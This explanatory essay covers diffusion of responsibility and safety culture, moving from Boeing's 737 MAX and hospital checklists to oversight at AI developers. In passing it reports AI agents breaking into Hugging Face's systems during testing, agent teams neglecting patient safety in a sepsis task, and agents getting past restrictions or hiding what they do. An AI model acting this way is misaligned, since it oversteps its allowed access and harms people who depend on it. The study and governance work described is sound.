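A warning can reach the right people and still have no effect. Each of them may assume that somebody else is dealing with it, or the person who receives it may report to managers who want to release the product.

People often feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

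In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, 85% of people who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, so five listeners would be no more reliable than one. A company that adds reviewers to a release may likewise gain less safety than it expects.

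People in larger groups are not always less likely to act. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that a bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and more often when more people were present. But people watching a street fight can see that it is an emergency and whether anyone has intervened, whereas an odd test result is ambiguous and a reviewer usually can't see what colleagues in another department have done about it.

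### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Barkett and colleagues trace the MCAS software back to commercial competition. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. The larger new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was meant to compensate. Boeing also wanted regulators to treat the MAX as a variant of the old 737, so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training.

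MCAS was a minor system at first. It would act only when sensors detected both a steep nose angle and high g-forces, which is rare in airline service, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights then revealed handling problems at low speed. Engineers removed the g-force condition so that MCAS could also act at low speed, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing's staff assessed each change and found it acceptable.

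Without the g-force condition, one bad reading of the nose angle was enough to trigger MCAS. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A US House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

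The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the checking. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Many FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Barkett and colleagues add that FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about certification.

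The FAA had reasons to delegate to Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the arrangement had worked well for decades. But that record led the FAA to trust Boeing's work when it should have verified it independently.

The FAA failed to ground the MAX after the first crash, even though it had an estimate of the risk and the power to act. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash happened three months later.

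The evidence that the design caused the crashes is strong. Boeing's repair compares both sensors and stops MCAS from acting repeatedly, which would have prevented the sequence that brought down both aircraft. Fully independent certifiers might not have found the fault, because they too would have relied on Boeing to tell them about late changes.

### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies try to prevent such gaps with the three lines of defence, a scheme that divides duties between those who run a risky activity, those who oversee its risk and those who audit both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could adopt the scheme.

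1. The first line consists of the researchers and product managers who build the system. They identify risks, estimate them, reduce them and report what remains. Responsibility passes up through their managers to a senior executive, preferably only one, because two might each leave it to the other.
2. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance. They help the first line and also challenge it. A chief risk officer answers for the whole process.
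3. The third line is internal audit. Its staff check whether the other two lines do their jobs, and they report to the board of directors instead of to management.

Suppose the company building the medicines chatbot adopts this scheme. The engineers test the chatbot's advice on doses. A risk specialist notices that they have not tested doses for children and asks them to do so. An auditor later reviews ten past releases, finds that managers ignored the risk specialists in four of them, and tells the board. The directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, so they would be unlikely to find this out otherwise.

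The scheme could also reveal risks that nobody covers, either because no one is assigned to them or because two teams each believe the other is responsible. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

Critics say the scheme is bureaucratic and expensive, and that staff in different lines duplicate each other's work. Schuett accepts that this can waste money but argues that for catastrophic risks a company should prefer too many checks to a gap. That argument is reasonable if the extra checks add protection.

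A more serious objection is that having several lines of defence gives people a false sense of security. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The second line may be too close to the people who make the profits, lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only what the first line chooses to show it.

The last problem can remove most of the benefit of having three lines. If each line independently catches 80% of serious problems, all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the second and third lines only read reports from the first, they can't catch the 20% that the first line missed. FAA officials were in a similar position when they assessed an outdated description of MCAS.

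Schuett replies that these are mostly correctable faults in how companies apply the scheme. That may be right, but it makes the scheme hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisation used the scheme, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. For example, 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany reported that managers saw a greater fall in risk in audited units than in others. But heads of audit are not neutral judges of auditing, and the fall in risk that managers perceived may not have been real.

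### Who can stop a release at the leading developers

In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three lines of defence. Developers have since published more about who makes decisions on risk, partly because of new laws and the EU's code of practice, which calls for them to assign these duties. The Future of Life Institute compared the published arrangements of five American developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

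| Company | Who approves a release | What the board or another body can do | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, see the decision. They must approve it if the case relies heavily on risks that competitors already pose. It is unclear whether they can otherwise veto it | Yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures |
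| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision | Outside audits of security controls |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function", with no final decision-maker named | No board committee named | None described |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board has oversight, but its power over releases is unspecified | None described |
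| xAI | Not defined | No oversight body identified | None mentioned |

Safety advisers at all five have no published power to block a release that the top executives want. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The institute's panel wanted OpenAI to remove this power. But someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and advisers who faced no consequences for delay might block releases too often.

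One compromise leaves the decision with executives but makes it harder for them to ignore advice. Barkett and colleagues suggest that staff formally record safety objections, managers answer them in writing, and unresolved objections go to someone outside the management chain responsible for the release. OpenAI's board committee could review these objections if it heard about them in time. Reversing the decision after the release would be too late if people had already downloaded the model's weights.

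Responsibility can also be divided between legal entities. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one OpenAI company is responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's directors oversee serious risks for EU purposes. This gives European regulators a specific company to deal with, but engineers in California build the models whose risks these directors oversee.

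There is also a dispute about who at OpenAI has an overall view of catastrophic risk. The Financial Times reported that the company had split up its catastrophic-risk team, but OpenAI denies disbanding it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company says that its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle different risks. A single head of safety could prevent gaps between these teams, provided that person has the time and authority. OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August, so the rules on who decides may change.

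Control over releases does not cover risks that arise before a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, before there was any release to approve. The Future of Life Institute also reports that outside testing of an OpenAI model finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still working on the rules.

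The training pause in August showed that OpenAI's leaders would stop expensive work after a serious incident. It is harder to know how they would respond to a warning if no incident had occurred. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how often their safety advisers recommended a delay and how often executives overruled them.

### Blame and the last person in the chain

When many people contribute to a failure, the last person to handle the system often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the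 pilots of Air France Flight 447, who lost control of their aircraft over the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

Prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car but not Uber. After the 737 MAX crashes, some American politicians blamed poorly trained foreign pilots, although Boeing had left MCAS out of pilots' training before the first crash. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

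The idea does not excuse every operator. A fair test is whether the person had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. Uber's operator had some of each, while the Lion Air pilots had very little information.

AI developers can create a moral crumple zone through what Kroll and colleagues call "kicking the can" to users. Developers often promise that a human will check what the system does, but people are bad at supervising machines that seldom fail.

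In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they started to miss more of the jumps. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave participants a simulated flying task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose system was consistently reliable noticed only about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose system varied in reliability. Participants whose only task was to monitor the system did it well, so the problem in this experiment was divided attention.

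These findings mean that improving an automated system can make its human supervisor less effective. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a related difficulty in which designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hardest ones to people, who then get less practice.

Suppose an AI agent asks an employee to approve 200 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The employee will see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days. Someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.99% of the time, and will probably be blamed when a dangerous action gets through. The company could do better by blocking some actions outright and asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo. It could also insert harmless test requests to check whether the employee is paying attention, as airports do by showing baggage screeners images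 of fake weapons.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can also each leave a problem for the others to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project-manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts, one for each coder agent, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

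In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would have paid to treat only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

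Teams of agents usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender meant to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer that tests a model only on its own therefore cannot predict how a team of copies will behave.

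To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. Coders tended to keep to their own part of the job even when they saw a harmful result.

The researchers then estimated how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team, and how much of that improvement remained after they accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

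| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Extra share after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

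The three behaviours account for most of the difference between single agents and teams, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility. The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. It barely affected whether agents tested the software, but seems to have helped by making them more cautious.

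Only the combination of lead and document worked reliably. In the recommender task, it brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent. The lead alone worked well with three of the five models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

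Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead who had authority over them scored better than the single agent.

A higher safety score does not always mean a better decision. Software that treated every patient would have caught 100% of sepsis cases, but at enormous cost. In the recommender task, neither goal could be met, even on its own. The software had to recommend 50 of 90 articles, and only 45 were free of misinformation, so at least 10% of its recommendations would contain it, above the 5% limit. The link between the three behaviours and safety was also much weaker in that task, and appeared consistently only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, where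 two of the four researchers work.

The study still adds to the research on people. An AI agent has no salary or promotion to lose, so fear of a manager is unlikely to explain the gap. Dividing up the work may be enough to leave no one responsible for a risk. Human teams may not respond to the same remedies, but a company that runs teams of agents can easily test whether appointing a safety lead helps.

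### What outside auditors can check

An internal auditor can tell the board that executives ignored a warning, but people outside the company have little reason to trust the auditor's favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts examine the most advanced developers, using confidential information, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The experts would look at the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions.

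Outside auditors with access to staff and internal records could check whether a company's public claims match its practice, and whether its executives told the board about their advisers' objections. They could also examine the board itself, which is very hard for internal auditors because they report to it. Auditors who worked for several developers could notice if one company's standards were unusually low.

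An audit proves less when auditors have to rely more on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a company that receives a favourable audit today may still have hidden something important.

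Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. The company usually pays its auditors, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want findings to expire when a system changes. Schuett adds that outsiders may lack context and see a company only at one moment, and therefore recommends external audits as a supplement to internal ones.

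In November 2026, OpenAI started a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot could give assessors much better access than a few days of testing before a launch, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI could withdraw if the findings became inconvenient.

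A legal requirement would reduce that dependence. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety rules. An auditor who checks compliance may still miss a danger that the rules do not cover. Anthropic's yearly review could miss one too, because it considers only whether the company followed its procedures.

The FAA was independent of Boeing and could legally ground the MAX, yet it relied on Boeing's staff for analysis and let the aircraft fly after its own analysts predicted more crashes. Most auditors of AI developers would have less power than the FAA. They could report that executives had overruled their safety advisers, but stopping the release would be up to the board, a regulator or a court.

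## Whether a better safety culture reduces accidents

The power to stop a release does little good if nobody who has it is willing to use it. Investigators often blame such reluctance on a poor safety culture and recommend a better one. Researchers have used two main methods to test whether a better culture would prevent accidents. Some compare workplaces whose staff describe safety differently, and others change how people work and count the deaths or injuries afterwards.

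### How safety climate surveys work

Researchers cannot observe culture directly, so they usually measure safety climate by asking employees how far they agree with a list of statements. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of 60 statements at US nuclear plants. Staff rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other statements covered training, managers' decisions and whether people were afraid to report their own mistakes.

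A climate is supposed to be shared, so researchers check that a group's members give similar answers before averaging them. If half of a team answers 7 and the other half answers 1, the average of 4 describes nobody's experience. Averages can also hide differences between ranks. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always view safety culture more positively than the people doing the work.

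The wording of survey statements also matters. At the nuclear plants, statements about the respondent's own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers were largely unrelated to how well a plant performed. People tend to describe their own attitudes more favourably than their employer's.

Some safety climate surveys also ask how dangerous the job is. A roofer will report more danger than an accountant and is more likely to get hurt, even if the roofing company takes safety seriously. Including such questions makes safety climate look like a better predictor of injuries than it is.

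### Climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 across 13 samples (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Individuals' own views of the climate correlated much more weakly with their accidents, at −0.14.

A correlation of −0.39 means that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups. If both measures followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true of injuries, about 63% of the groups with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 50% if climate and injuries were unrelated.

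The tendency of cheerful people to answer every question positively cannot explain the whole result. Among groups, the correlation was −0.42 when injury data came from medical or official records, but only −0.21 when it came from staff reports, which just two samples used.

Many of these studies measured safety climate after the injuries had happened. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies by whether climate or injuries came first. A group's climate had a correlation of −0.24 with its later injuries, and its injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with its later climate. The difference is too small to mean much, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found a stronger correlation when climate came first. But people seem to think less of their employer's approach to safety after a colleague gets hurt.

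Even studies that measured safety climate before injuries are hard to interpret. Suppose a factory has an unreliable press. It injures several people one year, so staff rate the climate poorly, and it injures several more the next year. The poor rating came before the second group of injuries and predicted them, but the press caused both. Replacing the press would reduce injuries, but a campaign to change attitudes might not.

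The results also varied widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that 95% of the true correlations between climate and later injuries lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries. The correlation was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because the climate changed during that time. Staff's belief that managers were committed to safety was the most dependable predictor, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range that excluded zero.

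Underreporting could instead make the relationship between safety climate and injuries look weaker than it is. A US government audit suggested that employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, partly because they fear discipline, and Edmondson's hospital research suggests that people hide more injuries where the climate is bad.

He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, cite meta-analyses as showing that safety climate is "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". That fairly describes the average result, and a company can treat a poor climate score as a warning without knowing whether the climate causes the accidents. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who work on safety culture in the nuclear industry, go further and cite the same meta-analyses as evidence that safety performance improves as culture improves. But most of the evidence compares workplaces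 with different scores rather than following one workplace as its score rises, so it cannot show what a company would gain by raising its own score.

### Safety culture at US nuclear plants

Workplace injuries differ in kind from reactor accidents. Nuclear accidents are too rare for a correlational study, so Morrow and colleagues used more frequent signs of trouble, such as emergency shutdowns. In summer 2010, an industry body surveyed randomly selected staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. The researchers compared average scores from 2,876 people with 11 measures of performance from 2010 and 2011. The table gives seven of these measures.

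| Measure of poor performance | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Inspectors' findings about how staff identify and solve problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
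| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*Statistically significant.

Plants with better scores generally performed better. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and performance, 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Shutdowns and impurities are also fairly objective measures, whereas an inspector who already has a low opinion of a plant might look harder for faults there.

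But only three of the 11 measures had a significant correlation in both years. In both years, the overall score had no significant correlation with worker accidents, the measure closest to what the meta-analyses had studied. Morrow and colleagues suggest that these accidents may be less related to culture than other kinds of performance are. If so, a company cannot use its worker injury rate to judge how well it controls catastrophic risks.

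The researchers also say that a single survey cannot show cause and effect. For example, a plant with old equipment might shut down often and frustrate its staff, who then give it a poor score. Two of the three researchers worked for the nuclear regulator and the third for the industry body that owned the survey, so all three had professional reasons to hope it would prove useful, but they reported the weak results as well as the strong ones.

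### Team training in veterans' hospitals

Better evidence about causes comes from organisations that changed something and measured the results. From 2006, the US Veterans Health Administration trained its surgical teams in methods borrowed from aviation. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to hold a short checklist-guided discussion before and after each operation. Coaches then followed up by telephone every quarter for a year.

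*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills et al., 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received team training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Surgical death rates fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. Each extra quarter in the programme was associated with a further fall of about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 operations.

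Staff described how the discussions might have prevented harm. For example, some teams discovered just before an operation that the patient was taking blood thinners. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) later reported that complications had also fallen. Its data came from the same programme, so the finding is not independent confirmation.

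The main weakness is that the two groups started with different death rates. The trained hospitals had 17 deaths per 1,000 operations before the programme, the untrained ones had 15, and both ended with 14. Hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve without any help, so some of the trained group's larger fall may have been a return to normal. When the researchers matched hospitals with similar starting rates, the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. But the order in which hospitals were trained depended on their schedules and readiness, and the readier ones may have been improving anyway.

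The study also did not measure safety culture. Nearly two-thirds of the trained hospitals reported better teamwork, but this was their own assessment. The training may have saved lives by changing what staff believed about safety, or simply by making them check for blood thinners.

### Why the surgical checklist worked in one study and not another

Researchers have tested the same kind of practice in surgery, using a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. It covers the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and equipment, and requires everyone in the operating room to introduce themselves by name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell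 by almost half.

Many health systems then adopted the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to use it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist, and found no significant improvement.

| Setting | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
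|---|---|---|
| All eight hospitals in the first study | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| The four in high-income countries | 0.9% to 0.6% (not significant) | 10.3% to 7.1% |
| The four in poorer countries | 2.1% to 1.0% | 11.7% to 6.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

The results for deaths conflict less than they appear to. In the first study, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant in high-income countries, which are the fairest comparison with Ontario. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent, and their results were compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth. The results for complications are much harder to reconcile, although the two studies counted them differently. In the first study, trained staff followed patients and searched their charts, while the Ontario researchers used administrative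 records, which miss many complications.

The first study probably exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so its estimate would include the effect of anything else that improved at those hospitals. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, and teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. This is a useful gain, but it seems too small to have halved deaths unless the checklist also improved care in ways the researchers did not track.

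The hospitals in the two studies also introduced the checklist differently. At each of the eight hospitals, a local leader told staff where their care was falling short, adapted the checklist to their routine and taught them to use it. Ontario hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing, which would be symbolic compliance. Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations, so their data cannot confirm this explanation.

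A randomised trial suggests that the checklist can work when teams do use it. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals start using it in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not significantly. In an earlier study, Haugen's group found that introducing the checklist did little to change the safety culture staff described in surveys. A good practice may therefore prevent harm before the culture improves, or without improving it.

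### A good survey before a blowout

Some critics doubt that surveys measure culture at all. On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha and rose through the surrounding sea. A spark could have ignited the gas. Most of the 216 people on board left by helicopter while a small crew stayed to stop the flow, and nobody was hurt.

The platform's operator, Statoil, had surveyed the staff about safety culture the year before the blowout. Stian Antonsen compared their answers with the investigators' findings in *Safety Culture Assessment* (2009). Staff had described a workplace where people followed the rules and took safety seriously. The investigators found problems that the survey had given no reason to suspect. People had failed to follow procedures, risk assessments were poor, and managers had been too little involved in planning the work on the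 well.

Antonsen concludes that safety culture surveys mostly capture the attitudes people are willing to express, and miss the habits and assumptions they take for granted. Someone who always skips a step may no longer think of it as breaking a rule, so an organisation where deviance has become normal can still score well. Antonsen therefore doubts that surveys can predict major accidents, and recommends that researchers also interview people and watch them work.

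One platform is too small a sample to show how often surveys fail. The investigators also knew about the blowout, so hindsight may have made the culture look worse to them. Statoil's survey covered the whole workforce, including cooks and cleaners, while a few specialists planned the work on the well. The answers could have been accurate about most of the platform but useless for judging the specialists' decisions. That would still be a serious limitation, because a handful of people can cause a disaster in an otherwise careful organisation.

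The nuclear results partly support the use of surveys, because plants with lower scores had more shutdowns. Overall, the evidence suggests that a bad score is a reason to investigate, but that scoring well is only weak evidence that an organisation is safe.

### Whether managers can install a culture

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She reviews how people talk about safety culture and finds that many treat it as a set of attitudes that cause safe behaviour, or as something managers can engineer. Silbey thinks both views misunderstand culture. People create it continually as they work together, argue and make sense of events, so it does not belong to management and nobody can install it.

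She also objects that talk of safety culture leaves out power. Staff and managers often want different things for legitimate reasons, and they have unequal influence over what happens. A programme based on the assumption that everyone shares one set of values hides these conflicts. It also tends to direct attention to the attitudes of people at the bottom, which managers can try to correct, and away from the budgets and deadlines set at the top. The organisation can then blame an accident on its workers' culture without changing its own priorities.

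Boeing illustrates her point. Of the employees who checked its aircraft for the regulator, 39% said they felt undue pressure. Removing that pressure would have required changing who could apply it, because better attitudes among those employees would not have stopped it.

The hospital studies are a partial answer to Silbey's criticism. Managers at the veterans' hospitals introduced new habits, and fewer patients died. But besides encouraging people to care about safety, the programme closed operating rooms for a day, at some cost, and gave nurses permission to challenge surgeons, which slightly changed who had power over whom. Her criticism is strongest against posters, slogans and training that leave spending and authority unchanged.

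It is also unclear how organisations acquire a good culture. A literature review written by PNNL, a US government laboratory, for the nuclear regulator called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen one. Miller and colleagues advise companies to start with how managers behave and make decisions. This fits the finding that managers' commitment is the most dependable predictor of injuries, but that too is a correlation.

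### What carries over to AI

David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that other safety measures depend on a company's culture. Companies can learn from audits and standards if they care about safety, but will otherwise treat them as a formality. He also explains why a safety culture will be hard to build.

- People in AI disagree about which risks are real, and a safety culture usually needs some agreement about what to prevent.
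- Pilots may die in their own crashes, but most harm from AI falls on other people or may lie far in the future, so daily work does not remind developers of it.
- Other industries reinforce their cultures with routines such as checklists and drills, which suit familiar dangers better than new ones.
- AI took its habits from universities, where researchers value openness and seldom consider risks from their work, and from start-ups, which value speed. Established habits are hard to change.

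Manheim suggests that developers make up for some of the missing routines with hazard analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. His argument is plausible, but he infers it from other industries. Audits are also meant to improve safety culture, yet they work best in companies that already care about safety. Manheim thinks they can still help elsewhere, by at least making a company's lack of care widely known.

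His point about who gets hurt also affects which evidence is relevant to AI. In most of the injury studies, the people surveyed were themselves at risk, so they had a personal reason to work safely. An AI developer's staff are rarely in physical danger from their own models. Surgical teams are a closer parallel because the patient bears the risk, and the hospital studies are also the ones in which somebody changed a practice. For both reasons, the hospital studies are a better guide for AI than the much larger literature on factories and building sites.

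Surgery also differs from AI development because a surgeon may perform the same operation hundreds of times, and doctors know what usually goes wrong. A checklist for a new AI model can cover only the dangers that someone has already thought of. The lessons of high-reliability organisations are limited for the same reason, since those organisations understood their technology well. The discussion before each operation may carry over to AI better than the checklist itself. For example, before an AI evaluation starts, the people running it could take five minutes to say what the agents can reach, who is watching them and what would make the team stop.

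Safety climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, even in industries where equipment lasts for decades. An AI developer may double its staff and release several models in a year, so a survey from January may be out of date by December.

It is hard to check whether any measure of culture works because few accidents have been recorded. If the true correlation between culture and accidents at AI companies were −0.24, the figure Beus and colleagues found for later injuries, researchers would need about 134 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers. With nine companies, only a correlation stronger than about 0.67 would be statistically significant.

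Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing teams inside companies and counting events that happen more often than accidents, as Morrow and colleagues did with shutdowns. These might include agents getting past a restriction, alerts that nobody answers in time, and safety tests that staff skip. A company could introduce briefings to its teams in random order, like the Norwegian hospitals, and have reviewers count these events in a sample of logs. The counts should come from reviewers rather than staff reports because briefings may also encourage staff to report more.

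Minor incidents are a useful guide to the most serious harms only if the two share causes. At nuclear plants, worker accidents turned out to be a poor guide to other problems. Similarly, a team that prevents hundreds of small errors by AI agents may still be unprepared for a model that hides what it is doing.

Weak regulation also makes it harder to test whether a better safety culture reduces AI accidents. Nuclear researchers could test their survey against plant performance because the regulator and the industry's own body already collected the same data from every plant. AI developers have no equivalent duty to record such data in a common form, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by what they publish.

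### Rating AI developers from outside

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index of AI companies in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and its panel of experts graded each company in every area from A+ to F. The table shows the overall grades and four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
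|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D− |

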